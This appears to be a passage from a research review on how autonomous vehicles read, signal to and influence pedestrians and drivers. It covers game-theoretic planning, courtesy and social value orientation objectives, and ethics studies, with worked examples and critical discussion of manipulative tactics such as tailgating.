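These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because Amann and colleagues approximated their formulas from earlier studies and tested the planner in simulation. The formulas also don't penalize harsh braking, so the estimated chance keeps rising as the car brakes harder, whereas real pedestrians back away. A car therefore needs a limit on how hard it brakes, similar to Dragan and Srinivasa's cap.

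Very brief cues may also fail. In the model, a pedestrian checks the car only at intervals, so she could miss a short dip in speed. Lee and Domeyer describe a simulator study in which an oncoming vehicle slowed briefly to show its intention to drivers considering overtaking. The researchers found no effect on the drivers' decisions or response times, perhaps because the changes were too small to perceive in the simulator.

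### Probing another driver in a lane change

Drivers move to find out what others intend as well as to show their own intentions. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models both for a driver who wants to change lanes in front of another driver. She does not know how much he minds having a car close in front of him, and he does not know how determined she is to move over.

The model measures communication by how much it changes beliefs. If someone's beliefs shift from probabilities *p*₀ to *p*, the information gained is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*p*₀) over all possibilities. Li and colleagues use "pride" for the information her movement gives him about her determination. "Prejudice" is the information his movement gives her about his unwillingness to yield, so it measures how wrong her first impression was. "Inquiry" is how much she can expect to learn from his response to a move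 she is considering.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that he would let her in. If she holds her speed, he will carry on as before whether or not he is willing, so she learns nothing. She can learn more by slowing slightly and drifting towards the lane marking, because a willing driver might then drop back nine times in ten and an unwilling one only once in ten. Seeing him drop back would raise her confidence that he is willing from 50% to 90% and reduce her uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47.

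Li and colleagues fitted the model to 42 lane changes from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks. In one, a driver on US Route 101 slowed down before moving in front of another car. A version of the model without communication predicted that she would stay in her lane and speed up, which would have served her immediate interests slightly better. The full model predicted the slowing because it gave that move almost twice the inquiry value. Its prediction of her position three seconds later was up to 6 metres more accurate. This improvement does not prove that she was probing, as she may only have been keeping clear of a car ahead in the new lane.

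When drivers had to change lanes, such as at a merge, including communication in the model cut its average error on test scenes from 1.72 to 1.46 metres. When the lane change was optional, the error fell less, from about 1.14 to 1.07 metres. But the test and training scenes came from the same lane changes. Li and colleagues cut each interaction, typically about 15 seconds long, into 50 three-second scenes, which must overlap. The test therefore gives little evidence that the model would work for other drivers.

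They also conclude that inquiry contributes more than pride. Their test results support this for optional lane changes, where removing pride made a negligible difference. For necessary lane changes, removing either inquiry or pride did about equal harm.

Ten drivers then acted out merges in paired simulators and rated each other. At low levels of pride, drivers whose movements scored higher for pride tended to feel they had expressed themselves more clearly. This pattern did not hold at higher levels, where road rage seemed to interfere. Ratings of how well drivers understood each other were only weakly related to the model's measure.

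An AV may not become legible by copying people. The fitted weights on pride were negative on average, which Li and colleagues take to mean that drivers seldom choose to make their intentions clear when changing lanes. Probing can also be dangerous. When the researchers replaced their measure of inquiry with one that rewarded the most extreme difference in responses, the simulated driver probed more aggressively and in one case crashed.

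### The family who waved the car on

A readable movement can still mislead if the car does not follow through. Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen found an example in the YouTube footage they analysed for *The Halting Problem*. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a family of four waiting to cross a residential street in the United States at a point with no crossing. A driverless car approached and slowed down, and the two adults waved it on. It stopped beside them anyway and stayed there for 11 seconds. When they began to walk, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the pavement. A passenger in the back seat shouted an apology, explaining that the car was self-driving.

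The car's movements would ordinarily be understood as offering to let the family cross, repeating the offer after they had declined it, and withdrawing it once they had accepted. The car braked properly, but it failed to take account of the wave and then of the family stepping out. Legible motion would not have helped, because the family had understood the stop and the car then did something else.

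Brown (2024) attributes such failures partly to what the software leaves out. It classes every human shape as a pedestrian, whether the person is running for a bus or marching in a demonstration, and it tends to stop the car when it encounters something unusual. In his recordings, cars sometimes stopped because a traffic cone was slightly out of place or another driver was slow to enter a four-way stop.

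Timing is part of the problem. In Stockholm University's 2026 account of the hesitation at four-way stops, Brown explains that people see a car move or slow slightly, take it as a sign of what the car will do next, and act on it at once. A self-driving car that takes several seconds to decide may respond after the chance to go has passed. Pelikan wants AVs to recognise when people are making room for them, then accelerate quickly to take the opportunity.

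Some of this may be out of date. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a San Francisco passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now finds they handle as well as an Uber. The 2023 footage predates that change. Brown's more recent account suggests hesitation has not disappeared, although he does not say how common it is.

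An experiment supports the idea that responding to people matters in itself. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared three AVs: one trained on human driving that adjusted to the other driver, one that always yielded, and one that never yielded. Drivers had better and less stressful encounters with the AV that adjusted.

### One movement, several observers

A car has only one speed and one position at a time, and everyone nearby sees them. When it brakes firmly to reassure a pedestrian, the driver behind has to brake too, perhaps without being able to see why, and a child further along the pavement may think the car is stopping for him. If the car moves towards the kerb to show that it is yielding, it may take space from a cyclist coming up on the inside. Unlike movement, a light can be aimed at a particular person, though not very precisely.

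One movement can also have two meanings, as with the robotaxi that might be yielding or pulling in for a passenger. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) observes that methods for showing a robot's intentions often assume that people will infer its future motion from its current path. But the robotaxi's path is the same in both cases for the first few seconds. To signal that it is picking someone up, the car could brake later and stop beyond the pedestrian, but only if there is somewhere to stop.

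Exaggeration doesn't help when the true goal lies between two others. Dragan and Srinivasa found that a straight reach for the middle of three objects was already the most legible, since leaning either way would suggest one of the others. A car that plans to slow down and pass behind the pedestrian has a similar problem, because braking harder would make it appear to be stopping and braking less would make it appear to be driving on.

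*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (2025) examined recordings of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found more hand gestures where right of way was unclear than where rules settled it. Pedestrians mostly gestured to thank drivers, while drivers gestured to settle who would go first.

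## The case for planning around people's reactions

An AV whose movements are easy to read still has to decide when to go, and it may never go if it assumes that nobody will make room. Suppose it has to join a busy lane where the cars are ten metres apart. If its software predicts each driver's path and treats that path as fixed, the AV finds no gap long enough and waits. A human driver would edge over, expecting someone to slow down. Supporters of planning around people's reactions want the AV to predict how people will respond to its movements and to choose those movements accordingly.

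### The freezing robot problem

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described this fault, known as the freezing robot problem, in robots that move through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although people would have let it through.

A simple predictor assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed, give or take some random variation. The area where each person might be therefore grows every second, until together these areas cover the whole floor. Researchers responded by trying to predict individuals more precisely, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this helps only when the crowd is sparse. Even if the robot knew everyone's path exactly, people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave no gap. The robot would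 have to go all the way round them, even if they were willing to make way. In one cafeteria run, a robot swerved so widely to avoid people that it hit a wall.

People get through crowds by adjusting to one another. Trautman's remedy is to predict all the paths together, treating the robot as one more member of the crowd. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person, then assigns a very low probability to any combination of paths in which two come too close. The most likely combinations are those in which the people and the robot steer around each other. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, then observes the crowd again and recalculates.

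In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with 488 runs in which a robot travelled six metres using one of several navigation methods. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering by remote control. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved. A slow robot that wrongly expects someone to step aside also does much less harm than a car making the same mistake.

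### A driver's response inside the car's plan

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to driving. Its method has three steps, which Sadigh describes in detail in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017).

The first step is to learn what a human driver wants. The model gives every moment of driving a reward, *w* · *φ*. Here *φ* is a list of features that engineers have chosen: distance from the road's edges, distance from the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. The weights *w* state how much each one matters to the driver. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from recorded driving to these weights. It assumes that drivers usually, but not always, choose what suits them best, so that the probability of a path *u* is

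*P*(*u* | *w*) = exp(*R*(*u*)) ÷ ∫ exp(*R*(*ũ*)) d*ũ*,

where *R* is the total reward along the path and the integral covers every path *ũ* the driver could have taken. The software then picks the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. If a driver repeatedly gives up speed to stay clear of other cars, closeness gets a large weight.

Sadigh's recordings came from one person in a simulator, driving among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Later researchers have used real driving data. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that its method made more accurate predictions on such data than other versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including in scenes where drivers interacted.

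The second step is to calculate the driver's best response to any plan the car might adopt. If the car's plan is *u*_car, her response is

*u*\*_driver(*u*_car) = the path *u* that maximises *R*_driver(*u*_car, *u*).

In the third step, the car chooses its own plan with that response built in:

*u*\*_car = the plan *u* that maximises *R*_car(*u*, *u*\*_driver(*u*)).

This is a nested optimisation, because the car has to solve the driver's problem to solve its own. It is also a Stackelberg game, in which the car commits to an action first and the driver responds to it. The car carries out only the start of its plan before observing her again and replanning.

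A fuller game would let the driver try to influence the car as well. Sadigh leaves this out because solving such a game takes too long, people don't solve games while driving, and a game may have several equilibria with no way to tell which one to expect.

### A merge worked through

Take an AV in the right-hand lane that is drawing ahead of a driver on its left and wants to move in front of her. The figures are invented. Let *g* be the AV's lead in metres when it moves over. She would like 20 metres of clear road ahead of her. She can lengthen the gap by slowing down, and each metre per second she gives up adds 4 metres by the end of the merge. If she slows by *v*, suppose the learned weights put her loss at

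*v*² + (20 − *g* − 4*v*)² ÷ 16.

The first term is her dislike of losing speed, and the second is her dislike of a short gap. Her loss is lowest at her best response, *v* = (20 − *g*) ÷ 8, which makes up half of the missing distance.

The AV loses one unit for every metre of lead, *g*, that it builds up before moving over, because that takes time. It also loses a quarter of the square of any shortfall from 20 metres in the final gap. If it treats her as a moving obstacle, it predicts that the whole shortfall will remain, so it minimises *g* + (20 − *g*)² ÷ 4 and waits for a lead of 18 metres. If it accounts for her response, it predicts that only half will remain, so it minimises *g* + (20 − *g*)² ÷ 16 and moves over with a lead of 12 metres. She slows by 1 metre per second, and they end up 16 metres apart.

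The difference was starker in Sadigh and colleagues' example of a lane change. The car that treated the driver as a moving obstacle merged behind her, while the car that anticipated her braking merged ahead. Other behaviour was less expected. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly to get a driver to go first, and on a wider road it blocked two lanes so that a driver would move to a third. The optimisation produced these movements, which nobody had programmed as signals, because the model predicted that they would work. User studies suggested that they did influence people.

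### Why the hierarchical planner splits the problem

The 2016 method assumes that the driver knows the car's plan and adapts to it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018), which Sadigh co-authored, pointed out that the driver cannot see the plan. She might guess where the car will be in half a second, but could hardly guess where it will be in five. She may also be trying to influence the car.

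In Fisac and colleagues' more realistic game, both parties observe the situation at every step and can change course. A computer solves the game backwards, working out what each party would do in every possible situation at the last step, then using those results to work out the step before, and so on back to the present. This is difficult because there are so many possible situations. Their simulation uses eight numbers to describe two cars, and allowing just 20 values for each number would produce 25.6 billion situations.

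Fisac and colleagues split the planning in two because strategic interaction and vehicle physics matter over different periods. Whether a driver gives way depends on several seconds of interaction, and a rough description of the two cars is enough to predict it. Exact steering and braking matter most in the next half second, when the two have little time to influence each other.

The strategic planner therefore looks five seconds ahead, in half-second steps. In its fuller version, it tracks only four numbers: the distance between the cars, their difference in speed and each car's position across the road. That leaves 226,800 situations, few enough to solve in advance and store in a table. The tactical planner looks half a second ahead and models the physics in detail. It scores each short path by its immediate reward plus the long-term value the table gives for its endpoint. The car can then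 accept a slightly lower immediate reward to reach a better position later.

The driver in the strategic game is imperfectly rational. The probability of each of her actions is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* is what the action is worth to her over the rest of the game and *β* is the planner's confidence in its model of her. If her only options are yielding and holding her speed, and yielding is worth 2 units more to her, the model gives an 88% chance that she yields when *β* is 1 and a 65% chance when *β* is 0.3. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, the car passed the driver when *β* was 1 and stayed behind her when *β* was below 0.3.

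Without the strategic planner, the car in the same test sped up, braked and stayed behind. Letting the tactical planner look two seconds ahead did not help, because its predictions still relied on the driver knowing the car's plan. When she held a slow, steady speed, the car braked abruptly because the planner kept predicting that she would accelerate out of the way. The strategic game did better because it let the car wait and observe what she did. However, these demonstrations used a simulated driver on a straight road, and the designers had set the car's objective to favor being ahead of her.

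Researchers have since adapted the approach to many kinds of road. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) surveys the results. Stackelberg games remain common for merging and roundabouts. Bayesian games suit merges where the other driver's type is unknown, because they give each type a probability and update it. At intersections without signals, some planners use level-*k* reasoning, which limits how far ahead people are assumed to think. A level-1 driver assumes the other driver ignores her, a level-2 driver assumes the other is level-1, and so on. Mean-field games replace many separate drivers with their average effect. Researchers also combine games with machine learning. Li and colleagues' model of lane changes, for example, gives each driver a learned reward and beliefs about the other driver. Making the simulations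 behind such work realistic is still a significant challenge, according to Lin and Tian.

### When a car gains by being easy to predict

People who meet the same kind of car repeatedly can learn how it behaves. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies how this learning changes the leader's best strategy. In the paper's example, a car with right of way approaches a pedestrian at the roadside, and both choose what to do at the same moment.

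| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Car stops** | Car 0, pedestrian 2 | Car 0, pedestrian 1 |
| **Car goes** | Car 2, pedestrian 0 | Car −8, pedestrian 1 |

Higher numbers are better. A pedestrian who waits for the car to stop can cross legally, while one who crosses at once risks a fine. The −8 is the car's penalty for an emergency stop.

Let *p* be the probability that the car's software makes it stop. Waiting is worth 2*p* to the pedestrian and crossing is worth 1, so she waits if *p* is above one half. If she knows *p*, the best policy for the car is to stop just over half the time. She then always waits, and the car's payoff is about 1 per meeting.

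But she has to learn *p* from experience. Suppose she has met the car once and expects it to do the same again. If it stopped the first time, she waits at the second meeting, and the car earns 2(1 − *p*) on average. If it drove on, she crosses, and the car earns −8(1 − *p*) on average. Across both cases, the car therefore earns an average of (1 − *p*)(10*p* − 8) at the second meeting.

| How often the car stops | Car's average if she knows this | Car's average at the second meeting |
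|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 1 | −1.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At the second meeting, the best rate is exactly 90%, although this would earn only a fifth of the maximum if the pedestrian knew the odds. Karabag and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the inferability gap. For a pedestrian who responds roughly rationally, they prove that after *k* meetings the gap is at most a constant times √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*). Halving this limit takes four times as many meetings. A car that always does the same thing has no gap after the first meeting. Unlike legible motion, which helps someone tell what a car is going to do within a single meeting, this kind of predictability builds up over many meetings.

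They then had 24 people drive in a simulator. Each participant tried to turn left at a T-junction while an AV approached on the through road, and earned points like the pedestrian's in the table. Over 15 meetings, the AV stopped with a fixed probability between 10% and 90%. Participants' estimates of this probability settled quickly when the AV nearly always or nearly never stopped, and varied more at probabilities in between. The AV that stopped 60% of the time did worse than AVs that stopped 75% or 90% of the time, and it lost points on average, so always stopping would have been better.

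The AVs that stopped less than half the time did better than the theory predicted, partly because participants tended to stop even when crossing would have earned more. People would have more reason to stop on a real road, because in the experiment participants earned the same points for crossing in front of a moving car whether or not it had to brake hard, and nobody could get hurt. People also meet cars from several companies, whose software changes, so they may not get 15 chances to learn how one version behaves. People might also step out in front of a car because it reliably stops, which is the concern behind the Sequential Chicken model and proposals to punish people who do so.

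### When people do not respond as predicted

In the merge above, suppose the driver is looking at her phone and doesn't slow down. The gap stays at 12 metres, and the AV's loss is 28 units. If it had waited for a lead of 18 metres, its loss would have been 19. If she does respond, the loss is 16 units for the early merge and 18.25 for the later one. Merging early therefore has the lower expected loss only if the AV is more than 80% sure that she will respond.

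A reward learned in advance cannot provide that assurance for a particular driver. Sadigh's weights came from one person, and none of the features recorded whether the driver had noticed the car. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reply that the AV can estimate a driver's style or attention during the encounter, by comparing how she reacts with how different kinds of driver would react. It can also probe, as drivers do in Li and colleagues' model. The planner then scores an action by

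uncertainty before − uncertainty after + *λ* × the usual reward,

where *λ* sets how much the car's ordinary goals count against learning about the driver.

Suppose the AV is 60% sure that the driver in the next lane is attentive, and it drifts slightly towards her lane. An attentive driver might slow down four times in five, and an inattentive one only once in five. If she slows down, the AV's confidence that she is attentive rises to 86%, enough to merge early. If she doesn't, it falls to 27%, and the AV should wait. In tests by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, this kind of probing distinguished attentive drivers from inattentive ones much better than passive observation did.

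This is a good reply to the objection that drivers differ, but the car can only match a driver to one of the types in its model. Probing also brings the car closer to people who may not be paying attention, so the first movement has to be small enough to undo.

The assumption that the car leads is harder to defend. On the narrow road, an AV that expects the northbound driver to give way will go. If she expects the AV to give way, she will go too, and neither gets through. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues argue in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) that the assumption avoids an endless regress of each party predicting the other. They add that it matches observed behaviour because the car keeps replanning.

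Replanning helps only while the car still has room to back out. Leaving out the 2016 method's estimate of how each small change to the car's path would shift the driver's response made Fisac and colleagues' car less aggressive and saved computing time. When they restored the estimate, the car tried to merge before it had passed the simulated driver, and the two collided. She could accurately predict the car's movements half a second ahead, but she did not make way in advance as the planner expected.

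Planning around people's reactions is also hard to compute, because each additional road user multiplies the work. Trautman (2017) calculates in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that planning jointly for *n* agents over *T* steps takes on the order of 2^(2*nT*) samples. With five steps, that is about a billion samples for three agents and about a trillion for four. Fisac and colleagues therefore planned for one driver at a time. Lazar and colleagues had each AV consider its influence on a single driver and treated everyone else as moving obstacles whose movements were fixed.

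Faster parallel hardware and stored tables ease the problem, but Fisac and colleagues would need a table for each type of road layout. Mean-field games avoid modelling each person separately, but they seem better suited to a motorway than to a crossing, where one child running into the road matters more than what pedestrians do on average.

### Influence and manipulation

A car that can predict people's reactions can also use them to further its own objective. In the merge, the driver's loss is 0.125 units if the AV waits for a lead of 18 metres and 2 units if it moves over at 12. The AV saves time because she gives up speed and following distance. Its planner uses her reward to predict what she will do, but its own objective does not include her loss. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the driver's actions.

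Some of the resulting behaviour is unpleasant. In one of Fisac and colleagues' simulations, the car drove up close behind a slower driver because the strategic planner predicted that she would move out of its way, a strategy they call "tailgating". The car would change lanes and overtake only if she stayed in her lane.

Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* defends influence as an ordinary part of driving. A driver who nudges into a lane gets the cars there to slow down, and Sadigh argues that AVs that do the same are more efficient and in many settings safer. The argument is convincing for nudging, because the other driver can see that the AV is starting to merge and can refuse to let it in by holding her speed. It is less convincing for tailgating or blocking two lanes, which work by making refusal unpleasant or impossible.

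Lazar and colleagues want AVs to influence drivers for a more public-spirited reason. If AVs can group together and follow one another closely, more cars will fit on the road. To make this happen, an AV might slow down in front of an impatient driver until she changes lanes. But they calculate that on a three-lane road, reordering the cars could raise capacity by at most 20% over the best assignment of cars to lanes. Even that would require cars of no length following one another with no gap, so the real gain would be smaller. The driver who has to change lanes might reasonably ask why she should be the one inconvenienced.

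Fisac and colleagues answer that a better model of people does not in itself make a car aggressive. The car's behaviour depends on its objective, which designers can write to penalise making others manoeuvre abruptly. Designers would still have to decide how much other people's losses should count, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) proposes including those losses in the car's objective.

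## The case for giving weight to other people's interests

In the merge described earlier, the AV's objective gave the other driver's loss no weight, so better prediction would not have made the AV more considerate. Supporters of giving weight to other people's interests see this omission as the basic fault, and argue that a car whose objective covers only its own progress and collisions will be inconsiderate however well it predicts people.

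According to *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, the weak predictions of older planners hid the problem with selfish objectives. These planners predicted where people would go and kept out of the way, so a selfish objective only made cars timid. Once planners accounted for how people would react to the car, the same objective led cars to cut in front of drivers and inch forward at intersections to go first.

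### An angle for how much others count

Psychologists study how people divide rewards between themselves and someone else, and express each person's preference as an angle called social value orientation. Someone with a given angle chooses the action with the highest

*U* = cos(angle) × own outcome + sin(angle) × the other's outcome.

| Angle | Name | Weight on own outcome | Weight on the other's outcome |
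|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | Competitive | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0° | Egoistic | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | Altruistic | 0 | 1 |

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) predicted drivers' behavior using an angle that represents how much weight a driver gives to other people's interests relative to their own. In the psychological research they cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic, so a model in which everyone is selfish will often be wrong.

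Their software first uses inverse reinforcement learning on recorded traffic to estimate what drivers value. It then calculates how an observed driver would move at each possible angle, and rates each angle by how closely the calculated path matches her real one. If an AV is waiting to turn left and an oncoming driver starts to slow, a prosocial angle fits her behavior better than an egoistic one, so the AV can expect a gap. The method looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's action is a best response to the other's, rather than assuming that the AV leads.

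Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 motorway merges from the NGSIM recordings. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes. Modelling drivers as egoistic players in a game cut the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the merge cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%, which reduces the error in metres by about 13%.

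Fitting any extra number to each driver might produce some of this gain. The estimates also change quickly. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the driver in the target lane was rated egoistic after two seconds, prosocial after five, when he dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. Personalities don't change that fast, so the angle seems to describe what a driver is doing at the time. A driver who drops back because he is afraid of being hit would get much the same estimate as one who does it out of kindness.

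The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it matters if engineers copy the angle into the AV's own objective. Schwarting and colleagues found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others, and suggest that an AV could also become more competitive when it merges. They also say a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative AV. Engineers cannot tell from the recordings which of these an AV should do.

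*SocialDriveGen* (2025) raises two further objections. A single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone, himself included, from a selfish one, who cares a lot about himself. Drivers also usually cannot see where others are going or why, so they can only be considerate about what they can infer, such as another person's safety and comfort.

### Courtesy compared with what?

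*Courteous Autonomous Cars* adds a penalty to the AV's objective for the inconvenience it causes another driver:

AV's total loss = its own loss + *λ* × max(0, her loss − her loss in the alternative).

Here *λ* is the weight on courtesy. The AV gets no credit for leaving her better off than in the alternative. The paper justifies this with the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

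In the earlier merge, the driver would have lost nothing if the AV had stayed in its lane, so the penalty is *λ* times her whole loss. With *λ* at 1, the best moment to move over is at a lead of about 14.7 metres instead of 12. This small delay raises the AV's own loss from 16 units to 16.4 but cuts hers by more than half, from 2 to 0.9.

Who goes first can depend on which alternative the AV's behaviour is compared with. The paper considers three: the AV is absent, it does everything it can to help the human driver, or it carries on as it was. Suppose a driver wants to turn right into a road where an AV is approaching from her left. If the alternative is that the AV carries on, she would have had to slow down anyway, so the AV causes no extra inconvenience by going first. Under either of the other two, she would have turned without waiting, so the AV slows to let her in. All three are reasonable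 readings of courtesy, but the third allows the AV to drive much as a selfish one would.

To see whether people drive courteously, the researchers took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California. They used 100 of them to learn two objectives, one with the courtesy term and one without, and tested both on the other 53. The objective with courtesy produced paths that were closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

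The method accounts for only one person's inconvenience. In one simulation, the AV's lane was blocked, and it had to wait for an oncoming driver before pulling out. With a high enough courtesy weight, the AV reversed to stop the car behind it from pulling out in front of the oncoming driver, helping her at the other car's expense.

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) defines courtesy as leaving the other driver's original plan undisturbed. It compares how likely each of her actions is with and without the AV there. The comparison penalises any change in her driving, including one that barely inconveniences her.

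### Learning to help as a group

Other researchers train altruistic AVs by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses this method for an AV that meets a pedestrian, partly because calculating an equilibrium takes a long time. The paper keeps the angle between 0 and 90 degrees so that the car will yield when it has to.

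In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained groups of AVs in a simulated motorway merge. Each AV's reward combined its own outcome with those of nearby vehicles, weighted by the angle. The AVs could share sensor data but could not agree on a plan. They learned to make room for a merging vehicle even when this slowed them down, and achieved more successful merges as a group than egoistic AVs did. The best angle lay between selfish and selfless. However, the researchers had designed the scenario so that no AV could open the gap alone, which favours cooperation.

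Toghi and colleagues rely on AVs to improve traffic because human drivers vary so much in how considerate they are. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) goes further and calls it unsafe to rely on people for this. Its AVs learn to form alliances and influence drivers for the good of the group. In one of Toghi and colleagues' illustrations, two AVs slow a driver down so that another driver can reach her exit. The slowed driver never agreed to give up his time for her, and he may not know why he is being held up.

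### Two considerate cars on a narrow road

Two cars that give weight to each other's interests still need a way to decide which goes first. The table shows the northbound car's weighted loss at three angles, using the narrow-road losses from the start of the report.

| Outcome | Egoistic (0°) | Prosocial (45°) | Altruistic (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 100 | 141 | 100 |
| Only northbound goes | 0 | 2.1 | 3 |
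| Only southbound goes | 3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Both wait | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

At 45 degrees, the southbound car's figures are identical to the other car's, so both cars rank every outcome the same way. Under Hammond and colleagues' strict definition, any remaining failure is miscoordination. But two outcomes tie for best, so the objective doesn't determine which car should go. As before, each car should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes.

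Prosocial cars are more likely to get stuck. When the other car is waiting, going saves the AV 2 seconds but delays the other car by 1 more second, so the net benefit is only 1 second. If both go, the AV counts both cars' crash losses. It should therefore go only if the chance of the other going is below 1 in 198, or about 0.5%, compared with about 2% for an egoistic car. If two prosocial cars each go at random with that 0.5% probability, both wait in 99% of meetings, compared with 96% for two egoistic cars going with 2% probability.

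Above about 63 degrees, where the tangent of the angle reaches 2, a car's objective favors waiting even if the other car is certain to be waiting too. Two such cars would wait indefinitely. Cars that give weight to each other's interests still need a signal, a readable movement or a rule, such as priority for the car going uphill, to get through.

Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, found that concern for others can also cause problems in more general games. They studied two players who choose quantities, such as how hard to steer or brake, and whose losses are quadratic. Even when both players were cooperative, some combinations of their social value orientation angles pushed the equilibrium towards infinitely large actions. Engineers therefore can't assume that raising a car's angle will always make it drive more gently.

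Concern for others settles who goes first when one party has much more at stake. Suppose the southbound vehicle is an ambulance, and making it wait counts as a loss of 60 seconds. If the AV goes first, its weighted loss is 60 × sin(angle), and if it yields, its loss is 3 × cos(angle). Yielding is better once the tangent of the angle exceeds 3/60, which happens at about 3 degrees. With an ordinary car, the AV would need an angle above 45 degrees to prefer yielding. Even slight concern for others is therefore enough to make the AV yield to an ambulance, provided it recognises the ambulance. It would have no way to detect that the driver of an ordinary car was rushing someone to hospital.

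### From crash dilemmas to ordinary driving

Much of the early work on AV ethics concerned unavoidable crashes. Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* gives a typical example, in which an AV must swerve towards either one person or five. Critics replied that AVs would hardly ever face such a choice, but would constantly have to decide how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to let another driver in. Developers also make these decisions in advance for a whole fleet, whereas a human driver makes them one at a time.

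Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, add that everyday driving continually shifts risk from one road user to another, and that braking does not avoid the question of who should bear it. In their representative survey in Germany, people used interactive graphics to choose how an AV should drive in different situations. Their choices differed significantly from those that would only avoid collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others.

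In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) want developers to look for such conflicts before an AV reaches the road. In their model, a conflict arises when an agent, given its beliefs, has no option that clearly serves its goals better than the others. Their first example is two vehicles arriving at the same time where a road narrows. Another is a lorry driver who slows down so that a second lorry can finish overtaking, although no rule requires it and he has a delivery to make.

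The method has five steps. Developers make rough assumptions about what people value, then model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of each party. A computer searches the model for situations where these conflict. The developers show these situations to the people affected, for example as animations. They then revise the model and repeat the search.

An AV might, for example, pass cyclists legally but close enough to frighten them, and be unable to detect their discomfort. Developers could give it a way to recognise discomfort, forbid close passes, or relax its travel-time goal so that it waits for more room. Talking to cyclists may also reveal concerns the developers had missed, such as noise or being splashed.

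Rakow and colleagues then limit which trade-offs the AV may make by itself. In their motorway example, it can balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic, but the driver has allowed at most 20% extra travel time. If the AV is 85% confident that the trip will exceed this limit, it asks her what to do. Asking the driver suits decisions that can wait a minute. On the narrow road, the encounter would be over before anyone could answer, so the developers would have to settle the priorities beforehand.

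The paper illustrates the approach with examples and does not test it on a vehicle. It also leaves open how often an AV may override a value before people should call it misaligned. One suggestion is a quota, such as requiring the AV to put the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled.

### What experts would do about a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked experts who work on AVs about a case where courtesy and the law conflict. They invited 35 and interviewed 18, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts first explained what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted their reasons into 13 categories, including safety, legality, fairness, efficiency and local custom.

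The experts then watched a video of an AV taking a passenger to an important meeting. The AV comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty. The researchers asked them what would happen next and why.

Many experts expected the AV to stay behind the cyclist because its software obeys the law, or expected an impatient driver to take control. Some also volunteered what the AV should do, and only one of them, whose field was AV law, said it should stay behind. Several others said it should overtake, partly because a car following closely can distress a cyclist and because a slow queue creates its own risks. Experts used safety as a reason both for following and for overtaking.

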